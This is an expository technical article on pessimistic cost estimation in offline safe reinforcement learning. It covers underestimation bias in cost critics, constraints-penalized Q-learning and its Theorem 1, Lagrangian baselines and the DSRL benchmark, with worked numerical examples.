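# Pessimistic cost estimation in offline safe reinforcement learning

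## Why policies learned from fixed data exceed their cost budget

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as it can over time. Usually the policy learns by acting and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, and nobody runs the new policy until training has ended. This suits factories, power grids and cars, where a bad experiment breaks things. Offline safe reinforcement learning also assigns a cost to every step, which might represent wear, energy or collisions, and requires the policy's expected total cost to stay within a budget.

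The policy has to meet its cost budget the first time it is deployed, but until then the designer can only estimate its cost from data that other policies produced. These estimates always contain some error. The error might be tolerable if overestimates and underestimates were balanced, but training a policy against the estimates skews the errors that affect it toward underestimates. One family of methods compensates by deliberately overestimating cost where data are sparse.

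### The budget and the two critics

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the system is in some state s, the policy π chooses an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a cost c and moves to a next state s′. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. If R(π) and C(π) are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost, the problem is:

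maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l

The number l is the budget. Some papers write it κ or ĉ.

The running example in this section comes from *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021), which studies simulated robots that should walk or hop without wearing out their motors. The action is the torque at each joint, the cost of a step is the amount of torque applied, and the budget for the discounted total cost is 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that applies the same torque at every step accumulates a discounted total of 100 times that torque, so the budget allows about 0.3 per step.

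This is a soft constraint, meaning that it limits the average cost across runs. A robot that incurs a cost of 10 in half of its runs and 50 in the other half averages 30, so it meets a budget of 30 exactly. A hard constraint would forbid violations at every step, which most of the methods that follow don't attempt.

To plan ahead, the algorithm learns two functions. The reward critic Qr(s,a) predicts the total future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and the cost critic Qc(s,a) predicts the total future cost. Both learn by the Bellman update, which moves each prediction towards a target made of one observed step plus a prediction for everything after it:

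Qr(s,a) ← r + γ · Qr(s′,a′)

Qc(s,a) ← c + γ · Qc(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would take in the next state. Suppose the robot applied a torque of 0.4 and the cost critic predicts 28 from the next state on. The target is then 0.4 + 0.99 × 28, or 28.12. Only the 0.4 is measured. The rest comes from the critic's own prediction, and training a critic on its own predictions is called bootstrapping. If the true cost from the next state on is 33, the prediction is 5 too low, and nearly all of that error passes to the estimate for the current state, and from there to the estimates for earlier states.

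Methods commonly enforce the budget l with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which turns the constrained problem into maximising R(π) − λ(C(π) − l). *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes λ as rising while the policy violates the constraint, which gives cost more weight in the objective, and falling when it doesn't. The algorithm can't observe C(π) offline, so it uses the critic's estimate instead. The same estimate therefore determines both which actions count as high-cost and how heavily the objective weights cost.

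### Actions that the dataset never tried

In the Bellman update, the state, action, reward, cost and next state all come from the dataset, but the next action a′ comes from the policy being trained. The behaviour policy (whoever or whatever produced the data) may never have taken that action in that state, in which case the action is out-of-distribution (OOD). A neural network still outputs a value for it, extrapolated from nearby training data. For example, the robot's log might contain gentle and vigorous strides, while the new policy chooses a sharp knee torque at a moment when no logged robot used one.

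Online training tends to correct this sort of mistake. The robot tries the sharp torque, the log gains a transition with the real cost, and the next updates correct the estimate. Offline, the log never gains that transition, so the estimate stays wrong. Training also makes the problem worse because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it pushes the policy towards high predicted values, and so towards the unseen actions whose values the critic has overestimated.

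Offline reinforcement learning generally addresses this problem with pessimism, which means assuming that an action is bad when the data offer no evidence about it. A pessimistic method therefore lowers the reward estimate for such an action and raises the cost estimate. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) does both for unsafe and out-of-distribution samples.

Because of this change of sign, some common techniques from ordinary reinforcement learning are harmful when applied to cost. One such technique is to train two reward critics and use the lower prediction. Xu and colleagues do this for reward but deliberately not for cost, where using the lower prediction would make the underestimation worse.

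A second difference between reward and cost explains why estimation errors that ordinary offline learning tolerates do much more harm in constrained problems. Maximising reward alone only requires knowing which action is better. If the reward critic overrates every action by 50, the best action still ranks first. Lee and colleagues point out that reward errors may be tolerable as long as the estimates keep the actions in the right order, whereas the algorithm compares the cost estimate directly with the threshold. If the robot's cost critic underrates every action by 5, the order is still correct, but a policy that appears to meet the budget of 30 can have a true cost of 35.

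The multiplier λ makes errors in the cost estimate matter even more. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how λ moves in the wrong direction when the true cost and the estimate are on opposite sides of the threshold. If a robot's true torque cost is 31, its critic estimates 29, and the threshold lies between them, the penalty on torque falls and the robot learns to use more. An error of 2 would hardly matter in a reward critic.

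Some algorithms now estimate reward and cost differently by design. For example, in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) pretrain the reward critic with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline method, and the cost critic with pessimistic estimation.

### How choosing among noisy estimates produces a bias

So far the errors could go either way. The step that tilts them is the choice of an action.

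Suppose that in one state, ten actions never appear in the dataset. Each has a true cost of 12, which exceeds the budget of 10. The cost critic is unbiased, and its estimate for each action is 12 plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 3. Each estimate has about a 25% chance of being at or below 10, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −2/3. The chance that all ten estimates stay above 10 is about 0.7475 to the tenth power, or 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one action appears to be within budget.

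If the policy then takes an action that passed the test, it incurs a cost of 12. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 7.4, so a policy that looks for low-cost actions will, on average, find one that appears well within the budget but actually exceeds it by a fifth. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but using the same noisy estimates both to choose the action and to judge it introduces a selection bias known as the winner's curse.

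The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. A network's errors for similar actions tend to be correlated, and if all ten errors were identical, the probability would drop back to 25%. But a robot with continuous torques has far more than ten candidate actions, and gradient-based training searches them extensively. Real cases presumably fall somewhere in between.

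Wu and colleagues give the general form. Whenever λ is above zero, the policy update pushes estimated cost down. If the estimate is the true value plus a zero-mean error, then the expected minimum of the estimates is at most the minimum of the true values:

E[min over π of Q̂c(s,π(s))] ≤ min over π of Qc(s,π(s))

The underestimated cost value is then used in the Bellman targets for other states, so the bias accumulates through bootstrapping. If each update adds a shortfall of δ to the target, the critic's estimate settles at δ/(1 − γ) below the true value. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the long-run cost estimate is 10 too low, which is a third of the robot's budget.

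The underestimation can be measured, at least in a simulator. Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, a widely used algorithm that adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic. They ran its current policy for 100 episodes to get a close approximation of the true cost, then compared that with the critic's estimate. The estimates were severely low, and the policy satisfied its constraint poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports the same comparison for constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, with 1,000 episodes per measurement, and finds consistent underestimation across several environments.

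Both experiments used online methods, which keep collecting fresh data, so neither is direct evidence about the offline case. The inference to offline learning still seems fairly safe to me, because the bias grows with the critic's error, and that error is larger where the critic has to extrapolate and nothing corrects it afterwards.

Overestimated and underestimated costs also differ in how long the errors last. Gao and colleagues note that overestimates don't spread far through the updates, because the policy avoids actions that appear to have a high cost. When costs are underestimated, the policy favours those actions, so the errors enter more and more targets and its behaviour becomes increasingly unsafe. In offline training, however, overestimates aren't corrected either, because the policy can't try the actions and observe their true cost. It stays within its budget but forgoes the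 reward from those actions.

In the ten-action example, adding a margin of 6, or two standard deviations, to every estimate means that an estimate passes only if its error is below −8. This lowers the chance that any of the ten actions passes from 94.5% to just under 4%. But an unseen action with a true cost of 7, well within the budget, now gets an estimate of 13 on average and passes only about 16% of the time. Rejecting such actions is called over-conservatism. Most of the later methods differ in how large they make the margin and where they apply it.

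### A price on cost and a limit on divergence

The first attempt at the offline problem did without any of this. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, treat it as a repeated game between a policy player and a multiplier player. In each round:

1. The policy player fixes the current λ, folds the constraint costs into the main objective, and solves the resulting ordinary problem by fitted Q iteration, which is a series of regressions on Bellman targets.
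2. A second procedure, fitted Q evaluation, estimates what the new policy would really cost. It uses the same regressions, except that the next action is the one the policy would take rather than the one with the best estimated value.
3. The multiplier player raises the price on any constraint that the estimates show as violated, and lowers it otherwise.

The rounds stop when neither player could gain much by deviating, and the result is a random mixture of all the policies found in those rounds. The method has performance guarantees, and Le and colleagues tested it on a small navigation task and on simulated car racing.

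Step 2 is off-policy evaluation, the estimation of one policy's cost from another's data, and the approach depends on its accuracy. Nothing in the game keeps the policy near the data. According to Xu and colleagues, the method assumes that the data-collecting policy explored sufficiently, which is seldom true of real logs. When they extended the method to their robots' continuous torques, it diverged on all three robots, which they attribute to value errors on OOD actions. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), who revived the game formulation in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify two further practical problems. The evaluation has to run several times in every iteration, which takes a lot of computation, and its errors propagate from one iteration to the next.

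An obvious repair is to forbid the policy from straying. Offline reinforcement learning already had tools for that, and safe reinforcement learning had the multiplier, so one can simply combine them:

maximise E[Qr(s,a)] subject to E[Qc(s,a)] ≤ l and D(π,πβ) ≤ ξ

Here πβ is the behaviour policy, D is a measure of how much two distributions differ, and ξ is a small number. Two such combinations are baselines throughout the literature. BCQ-Lag builds on BCQ, which trains a generative model of the behaviour policy and allows only small perturbations of the actions it generates. BEAR-Lag builds on BEAR, which penalises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that can be computed from samples. "Lag" refers to the Lagrange multiplier on cost. Guo and colleagues start from the same pair of constraints, with the KL divergence (the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities)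 as D.

Xu and colleagues call this the naive approach and argue that its two constraints, the cost budget and the limit on divergence from the data, may be impossible to satisfy together. Each of their datasets contains two million transitions, half from a safe policy trained to respect the budget of 30 and half from an unsafe policy trained only for reward. A policy that stays close to this mixture reproduces its share of unsafe actions and may exceed the budget, but to respect the budget it has to abandon much of the data, which may break the divergence limit.

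The severity of the conflict depends on ξ. Consider a state where the safe and the unsafe policy each supplied half of the data and never chose the same action. A new policy that copies only the safe one has a KL divergence from the mixture of log 2, about 0.69. If ξ is larger than that, the new policy can drop the unsafe actions and meet both constraints. If ξ is smaller, it has to keep some of them to stay within the divergence limit. If the unsafe policy had supplied nine tenths of the data, the divergence would be log 10, about 2.3. Raising ξ far enough always removes the conflict, but it also readmits the untested actions that the limit was meant to exclude. The argument therefore shows more a trade-off than an impossibility, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' use of "may".

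Guo and colleagues prove that a policy within a small KL divergence of the behaviour policy, measured in both directions, has a cost no higher than the behaviour policy's cost plus a penalty. This bound cannot guarantee that the learned policy stays within budget if the behaviour policy exceeded it. The penalty is also very loose because it includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a divergence of 0.01, and the bound's advantage term set to zero, the penalty is about 1,400, while the largest possible discounted cost is 100.

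Removing the unsafe transitions from the data makes it possible to satisfy both constraints, but Xu and colleagues object that this also removes the high-reward transitions. The vigorous robot's log contains many strides that a careful policy could use sparingly without exceeding the budget. The goal is to stitch together pieces of safe and unsafe runs into behaviour that neither policy showed, staying within the budget while earning more reward than the safe policy did.

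The combination also trains badly. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, BEAR-Lag had one multiplier for cost and one for divergence. Raising either multiplier to correct one violation caused the other, so the two rose in turn until reward had little influence. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves zigzagged. Lee and colleagues attribute the instability more generally to optimising the critic, policy and multiplier together, because each must keep adjusting to changes in the other two. Three years later, Chemingui and colleagues still reported that Lagrangian methods oscillate, diverge, or become so cautious that they earn almost no reward.

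The two central methods in this literature each drop one part of the approach that sets an explicit divergence limit and keeps the cost estimate within the budget. Constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), proposed by Xu and colleagues, drops the divergence limit and instead treats unseen actions as too high in cost. COptiDICE, proposed by Lee and colleagues, keeps an upper bound on cost within the budget instead of the estimate.

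### The DSRL benchmark and the baseline that only copies

For some years each paper in this area tested on datasets of its own making, which made the results hard to compare. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a common set, and most later results refer to it. The set goes by the name DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) and covers 38 tasks in three simulators:

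| Simulator | Tasks | What the agent does | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | A point or car robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or circles; five legged or swimming robots move under a velocity constraint | 51,709 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | Balls, cars, drones and ant-like robots run or circle, in shorter episodes | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives on roads of three difficulty levels | 9,000 |

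To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained a range of online safe learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost threshold, and logged the trajectories. They then plotted every trajectory by its total cost and total reward and thinned out the crowded regions. The resulting datasets cover most behaviour from cautious to reckless. A plant run under one operating policy for ten years would produce a much narrower log, so the benchmark also includes filters that thin the data, remove whole regions of cost and reward, or falsely relabel some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward.

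The benchmark has two metrics. Normalized reward places a policy's total reward on a scale between the lowest and highest totals recorded for the task:

normalized reward = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

A policy that earns less reward than any recorded episode has a normalized reward below zero. Normalized cost is the measured cost divided by the budget, with a small constant added to both to avoid dividing by zero when the budget is zero. A value above 1 means the policy exceeded its budget. Both metrics use undiscounted sums over an episode, so a method whose cost critic predicts discounted totals must first convert the budget to a discounted one.

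In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues trained every method under three budgets per task: 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. They used three random seeds and 20 test episodes each, and reported the average. Averaging favors methods that work across budgets, but it can also hide a failure under one of them. A policy with a normalized cost of 1.6 under the tightest budget and 0.6 under each of the two looser ones averages 0.93 and counts as safe.

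The benchmark includes CPQ, COptiDICE, and versions of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag that set the multiplier by PID control, an engineering rule that responds to the current excess cost, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. It also includes two baselines without a critic. Both use behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the actions in the data. BC-All clones the entire dataset, and BC-Safe clones only the trajectories whose total cost stayed within the budget.

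BC-Safe is a serious competitor because it never estimates the cost of an untried action. It therefore avoids the selection bias of the ten-action example, although small copying errors can still carry the policy away from the logged paths. It can't stitch together parts of different runs, so it reproduces runs that were already within budget and can't reuse a fast stride from a run that exceeded the budget as a whole. It is also tied to one budget, since a different budget requires selecting different trajectories and retraining. Xu and colleagues used a cloned safe policy in their experiments to check whether a method does any effective reinforcement learning or simply copies the data. A pessimistic method that keeps to the budget but earns less reward than BC-Safe has gained nothing from its critics.

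## How constraints-penalized Q-learning raises the estimated cost of unseen actions

CPQ adds a term to the cost critic's loss. This term raises the predicted cost of any action that looks unlike those in the dataset, ideally above the budget.

### The cost critic's loss

A standard cost critic minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the Bellman target. Xu and colleagues subtract an extra quantity from that error:

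loss = E[(Qc(s,a) − y)²] − α · E[Qc(s,ã)]

The pair (s,a) comes from the dataset, and y is its Bellman target. The action ã comes from ν, a distribution over actions that look out-of-distribution in the logged state s. The weight α is zero or positive.

The squared error keeps the predictions for logged actions near their targets. The loss also subtracts the average prediction for actions ã drawn from ν, so gradient descent raises those predictions to reduce the loss.

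For actions that are rare in the data but not absent, the estimate settles where the two terms of the loss balance. Suppose an action makes up 1% of the logged actions in a state, its Bellman target is 20, ν gives it probability 1, and α is 0.02. Its contribution to the loss is 0.01(Q − 20)² − 0.02Q, which is smallest at Q = 21. If the action's share were 0.1%, the minimum would be at 30, and at 10% it would be at 20.1. The overestimate therefore shrinks as the action's share of the data grows, without any explicit measure of uncertainty.

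### Why CPQ does not reverse the sign of conservative Q-learning

The loss closely resembles that of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for ordinary offline problems that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. CQL lowers the predicted reward of the actions that the current policy prefers. In its simplest form it does only that, and the resulting critic underestimates the value of every action. Kumar and colleagues found this needlessly pessimistic, so their main version also raises the predicted reward of the actions in the data. The net push on an action is then

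−α · (π(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − 1)

which lowers the estimate where the policy takes an action more often than the data do, and raises it where the policy takes it less often. What remains guaranteed is that the policy's average value is underestimated.

The obvious way to adapt CQL to cost is to reverse both signs in its penalty, raising the predicted cost of the policy's actions and lowering that of the logged ones. Xu and colleagues rejected this because it would also raise the cost of policy actions that are well represented in the data. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the average gap CQL creates is a Pearson χ² divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy, so there would be no net inflation if the two were identical.

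But the new policy isn't meant to copy the data. In the earlier example, a careful and a reckless robot each supplied half of the data for a state and never chose the same action there. Suppose the new policy has learned to always choose the careful action. The ratio π/πβ is then 2 for the careful action and 0 for the reckless one, so the reversed penalty raises the careful action's estimated cost by α and lowers the reckless action's by α. Both estimates move in the wrong direction, even though both actions have plenty of data.

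If every state looks like this and γ = 0.99, the careful policy's estimated long-run cost rises by 100α. An α of 0.1 would use up a third of the robot's budget of 30. Kumar and colleagues prove that maximising CQL's reward estimate amounts to maximising estimated reward minus a divergence penalty. Reversing CQL to overestimate cost would count that same penalty against the cost budget, which would bring back the limit on divergence that CPQ was meant to remove.

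It is unclear how much this would hurt in practice. In Kumar and colleagues' reward-only experiments, CQL did especially well on mixed data. It scored 91.1 on a walking robot task with a mixture of random and expert data, where no other method scored above 2.7. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's performance on such mixtures fell as the random share grew, though it may still have beaten other methods. Neither paper tests a cost constraint, and Xu and colleagues didn't include a reversed CQL among their baselines, so the case against it rests on argument rather than experiments.

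CPQ's penalty is more selective than CQL's, but it requires an additional model to determine whether each action belongs to the data distribution. CQL does not need to estimate the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues list this among its advantages, because such estimates are hard to get right when the data come from several sources, as they do in the settings CPQ is intended for.

### How the detector flags an action

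Xu and colleagues check only the actions that the current policy proposes, which are the ones that can enter a Bellman target or end up in the final policy. They therefore don't need to generate a representative set of unseen actions, which would be difficult because almost any action could belong in it.

The check uses a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an action, given the state, into a short code z. It outputs a normal distribution over codes, with a mean and a spread, rather than a single code. The decoder reconstructs the action from the code and the state. The procedure is:

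1. Before policy training begins, fit the CVAE to the logged pairs. The fit rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the KL divergence between each pair's code distribution and a fixed prior, the standard normal distribution. Xu and colleagues give the divergence a weight of 1.5.
2. During critic training, take a batch of logged states and sample n = 10 actions from the current policy in each of them.
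3. Run each sampled action through the encoder and flag it if the KL divergence from the prior is at least d.
4. Average the cost critic's predictions over the m flagged actions and use that average in the loss. If m is zero, the state contributes only its ordinary Bellman error.

For a one-dimensional code with mean μ and spread σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An action with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8 has a divergence of 0.17, and one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a divergence of 2.32, so a threshold of 1 would flag only the second.

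The test relies on the idea that common actions should have codes that are probable under the prior. Training encourages this for logged actions. But the encoder never trained on unseen actions, so it has to extrapolate, as the critic does, and nothing in training forces their codes away from the centre of the prior. A poor reconstruction might reveal an unseen action, but the test uses only the code. The detector can therefore miss some unseen actions, and how many it misses has to be measured experimentally.

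It also wrongly flags some actions as unseen, and the threshold d determines how many. Xu and colleagues tried setting d at the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of the divergences in the dataset. The 75th gave the best results; the 50th was too strict and the 99th too tolerant. At the 75th percentile, a quarter of the logged pairs lie above the threshold. If a policy reproduced the data perfectly and the divergences were distributed similarly in every state, an average of 2.5 of its ten sampled actions per state would be flagged, and at least one would be flagged in 94% of states.

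CPQ compares poorly with CQL when the policy matches the data, because CPQ's penalty still applies to a quarter of the policy's actions while CQL's two-sided penalty cancels out. CPQ does better in the example with the careful and reckless robots if the careful action has a typical code.

### How training sets α

A fixed α would need separate tuning for each task, so Xu and colleagues let training adjust it:

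minimise over Qc, maximise over α ≥ 0:  E[(Qc(s,a) − y)²] − α · (E[Qc(s,ã)] − l_c)

The target l_c is 1.5 times the budget in all of the paper's tasks, or 45 for a budget of 30. While the average predicted cost of flagged actions is below l_c, α grows and pushes the predictions up more strongly, and when the average is above l_c, α shrinks. α acts as a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that flagged actions have a high predicted cost, and is separate from the λ that penalizes the policy's cost.

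The target applies to the average estimate, so individual flagged actions can fall below it. If half of the flagged actions have an estimate of 70 and the other half 20, the average meets the target of 45, but the actions at 20 still pass a test against the budget of 30. The average also depends on how an implementation handles states without flagged actions. The published pseudocode assigns them a value of zero. If those zeros enter the average and only a quarter of the states contain a flagged action, the estimates for flagged actions have to average 180 before α stops growing.

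Adjusting α by gradient steps can also overshoot. Suppose a single table entry, for an action that never occurs in the data, starts at 20 with a target of 45, and α starts at zero. α is largest when the estimate reaches 45, so the estimate keeps rising while α declines. With small, plain gradient steps, it stops at 70, as far above the target as it started below, and no logged cost brings it back down. In a neural network, the entry shares weights with logged actions, which should dampen the effect.

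In d3rlpy, a software library for offline reinforcement learning, CQL's automatic tuning lowers α when a difference between action values is below a threshold and raises it otherwise. CPQ instead compares the average cost estimate of flagged actions with a fixed target. If the estimates for flagged and ordinary actions all rise by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, but CPQ's average moves closer to its target. This matters because much of the inflation that CPQ produces is shared by flagged and ordinary actions.

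### The fixed point in Theorem 1

Xu and colleagues analyse the loss in a tabular setting, where every state-action pair has its own entry and the critic can represent any set of values. Within one update the Bellman targets stay constant. For a single pair, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

2πβ(a|s)(Q − y) − αν(a|s) = 0

and therefore Q = y + (α/2) · ν(a|s)/πβ(a|s). Each update adds a direct penalty to the Bellman target. The penalty is largest for actions that ν picks often and the data contain rarely.

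Repeating the update feeds the raised estimates into later targets. Write Pπ for the matrix that averages over the next state and the policy's next action, Q̂c for the estimate at which the updates settle, and b for the vector of direct penalties. Then:

Q̂c = c + γPπQ̂c + b

The true cost satisfies the same equation without the penalty, Qc = c + γPπQc. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(I − γPπ)(Q̂c − Qc) = b

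and hence the formula in Theorem 1:

Q̂c = Qc + (α/2)(I − γPπ)⁻¹[ν/πβ]

The inverse matrix equals I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² and so on. Multiplying it by b gives the direct penalty now plus the discounted sum of expected penalties at all later steps. CPQ's critic in effect predicts the cost of a modified problem in which every flagged action has an added penalty.

Kumar and colleagues' result for the one-sided version of CQL has the same form, but with a minus sign, and with α instead of α/2 because they halve the squared error. It also includes a term for sampling error, which grows when a state-action pair has few observations, so α must be large enough to outweigh it. CPQ's theorem has no such term because it compares the estimate with the true cost as if the data gave exact Bellman targets. For an action that occurs three times in the log, the target may be well below the true cost, and part of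 the surcharge then only offsets that error.

### Two problems with the theorem

The theorem assumes that every action with positive probability under ν has support in the data, meaning πβ(a|s) > 0. An action that never occurs in the log violates this assumption. The loss has no squared-error term for that action, only −αν(a|s)Q, which keeps falling as Q rises, so the tabular loss has no finite minimum.

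This excludes almost all newly sampled actions when torques are continuous. Xu and colleagues define πβ by counting how often each action occurs in each logged state, and a new action almost never exactly matches a logged one, so its count is zero. Read literally, the theorem covers actions that are rare in the data but not actions that are absent from it. Kumar and colleagues make a similar assumption and say they do so for simplicity.

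Two other mechanisms in the implemented algorithm keep the estimates finite, though the theorem covers neither. The network ties the value of an unseen torque to the values of similar logged torques, and the automatic tuning reduces α once the average exceeds l_c. The algorithm also raises the estimates only in logged states. Kumar and colleagues note that a deployed policy may reach states outside the data, where this training has not corrected the critic. This remains a problem. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes learned policies that struggle with unfamiliar states as well as actions, which leads to constraint violations or over-conservatism.

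The other problem is an error in the proof. Theorem 1 also claims that the estimates of all flagged actions reach the budget l if α is at least

2ε · max (I − γPπ)(l − Qc)

where ε is the largest value of πβ/ν among the flagged actions. To derive this, Xu and colleagues multiply an inequality by I − γPπ and justify the step by saying that all entries of this matrix are non-negative. That is true of its inverse. The matrix itself has entries of −γPπ off the diagonal, and multiplying by negative numbers can reverse an inequality.

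A small example shows that the bound can fail. It has one state and two actions, each of which returns to that state and costs 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.99, the true long-run cost of either action is 20, which is 10 below the budget of 30. The flagged action makes up 1% of the data and ν puts all its probability on it, so ε = 0.01. Applying I − γPπ to the shortfall of 10 gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so the stated minimum for α is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002. The direct penalty is then 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. If the policy almost never takes the flagged action, later penalties add almost nothing, and the estimate is about 20.1 instead of 30.

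The conclusion can be rescued with a larger α. Since the inverse matrix starts with I and the remaining terms are non-negative, the total inflation of a flagged action is never less than its direct penalty, and the direct penalty is at least α/(2ε). It is therefore enough to choose

α ≥ 2ε · max(l − Qc)

over the flagged actions. In the example this gives 0.2, a hundred times the published value, and a direct penalty of 10, which lifts the estimate to 30 as intended. So it remains true that a sufficiently large α prices every flagged action with some support above the budget. What such an α does to the other actions is a separate matter.

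### How the inflation spreads to ordinary actions

Xu and colleagues write that with an appropriate α, CPQ overestimates only the cost of out-of-distribution actions and keeps the values "unchanged for in-distribution actions". But at their own fixed point, the cost values of in-distribution actions also change whenever the policy still takes actions flagged as out-of-distribution.

Keep the single state that returns to itself, with γ = 0.99. The policy takes the flagged action 5% of the time and an ordinary action the other 95%. The flagged action gets a direct penalty of 1, and the ordinary one gets none. Let x be the average inflation of the policy's next action. Then:

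- the flagged estimate rises by 1 + 0.99x
- the ordinary estimate rises by 0.99x
- the average is x = 0.05 + 0.99x, so x = 5

The flagged action's estimated cost rises by 5.95 and the ordinary action's by 4.95, a difference of only 1. The ordinary action never received a penalty, but its estimate includes the penalties from later steps, where the policy is predicted to take the flagged action repeatedly.

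The amount depends on how often the policy takes flagged actions and on the discount factor, which was 0.995 in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. For a direct penalty of 1:

| Share of flagged actions in the policy | Flagged, γ = 0.99 | Ordinary, γ = 0.99 | Flagged, γ = 0.995 | Ordinary, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 1.99 |
| 5% | 5.95 | 4.95 | 10.95 | 9.95 |
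| 25% | 25.75 | 24.75 | 50.75 | 49.75 |

A rise shared by both actions still matters, because CPQ compares its estimates with a budget. Suppose again that both actions have a true cost of 20 and the budget is 30. If the policy takes the flagged action 5% of the time, a direct penalty between about 1.7 and 2.0 works as intended, raising the flagged action's estimate above 30 while keeping the ordinary action's below it. The automatic tuning instead targets a flagged estimate of 45, which requires a direct penalty of 4.2 and raises the ordinary action's estimate to 40.8. Both estimates then exceed the budget, although both true costs are within it. With the same target, the ordinary action's estimate would stay within the budget only if the policy took the flagged action less than about 0.7% of the time. At 5%, the repaired bound on α gives a direct penalty of 10, which raises the ordinary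 action's estimate even further, to 69.5.

The spread builds up slowly because the predictions for the next state come from a copy of the critic that moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each training step. If the critic fits its targets immediately, the spread reaches half its final size after about 14,000 steps at γ = 0.99 and 28,000 at γ = 0.995. Xu and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps, which left ample time for the spread to build up.

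The example exaggerates how far the added cost spreads, because it makes the flagged action available at every step. If the policy takes flagged actions in only a tenth of the states it visits, the spread shrinks roughly in proportion. Once training has led the policy to stop taking flagged actions, the added cost no longer enters the estimates for ordinary actions, and they return to their true values. The claim that in-distribution costs stay unchanged is accurate for that end state. But the 75th-percentile threshold makes it harder to reach, because the policy has to avoid the less typical quarter of the logged behaviour as well as actions outside the data.

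The published results don't show how large the inflation was in practice. On the three simulated robots, CPQ stayed within its cost limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, so it can't have ruled out most useful actions. Its measured costs were sometimes below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the detector's false alarms. Inflation spreading through bootstrapping would have the same effect, and they didn't compare the critic's estimates with the true costs, which could distinguish the two explanations. Kumar and colleagues did make such a comparison for reward, and the one-sided form of CQL, which is more similar to CPQ's loss, gave lower values than the two-sided form. On the later benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that CPQ incurred almost no cost but earned little reward on the driving tasks, as would be expected from excessive inflation, and far exceeded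 the cost limit on the button-pressing tasks, which inflation can't explain.

Xu and colleagues noticed that the critic was distorted. They describe how high cost estimates for unseen actions also raise the estimates for logged actions near the edge of the data. This effect comes from the network's extrapolation and adds to the spread through bootstrapping. The critic worked poorly when they used it in an ordinary Lagrangian policy update, so CPQ uses the raised costs only to decide which reward estimates count.

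## How constraints-penalized Q-learning uses the raised costs to train a policy

CPQ counts an action's future reward only if the action's raised cost estimate is within the budget. How far the estimate exceeds the budget does not affect the policy.

### Why CPQ drops the usual objective

The standard way to use a cost critic is to train the policy to maximise Qr − λQc. In preliminary experiments by Xu and colleagues, this worked poorly with the inflated critic. They give no figures and say only that the critic is "distorted", but the form of the objective suggests two ways inflation could do harm.

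The raised costs affect the policy partly through the multiplier λ. In the single-state example of the previous section, both actions have a true cost of 20, but the automatic tuning raises the estimates to 45 for the flagged action and 40.8 for the other. When the policy takes the flagged action 5% of the time, its estimated cost is about 41, which exceeds the budget of 30. λ therefore keeps rising and reward counts for less and less, even though the policy's true cost is well within the budget.

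Inflation also changes the slope of the cost critic, which determines the direction in which the policy moves. If slightly more torque would add 10 to the reward estimate and 2 to the true cost, then with λ = 2 it would change the policy's objective by 10 − 2 × 2 = 6. But if the stronger torque lies at the edge of the data and inflation adds 15 to its estimated cost, the change becomes 10 − 2 × (2 + 15) = −24, and the policy moves away from a worthwhile action.

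This problem also occurs outside CPQ. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how systematic errors in value estimates affect competing reward and cost terms unequally, so training overemphasises one of them and the agent may learn very little.

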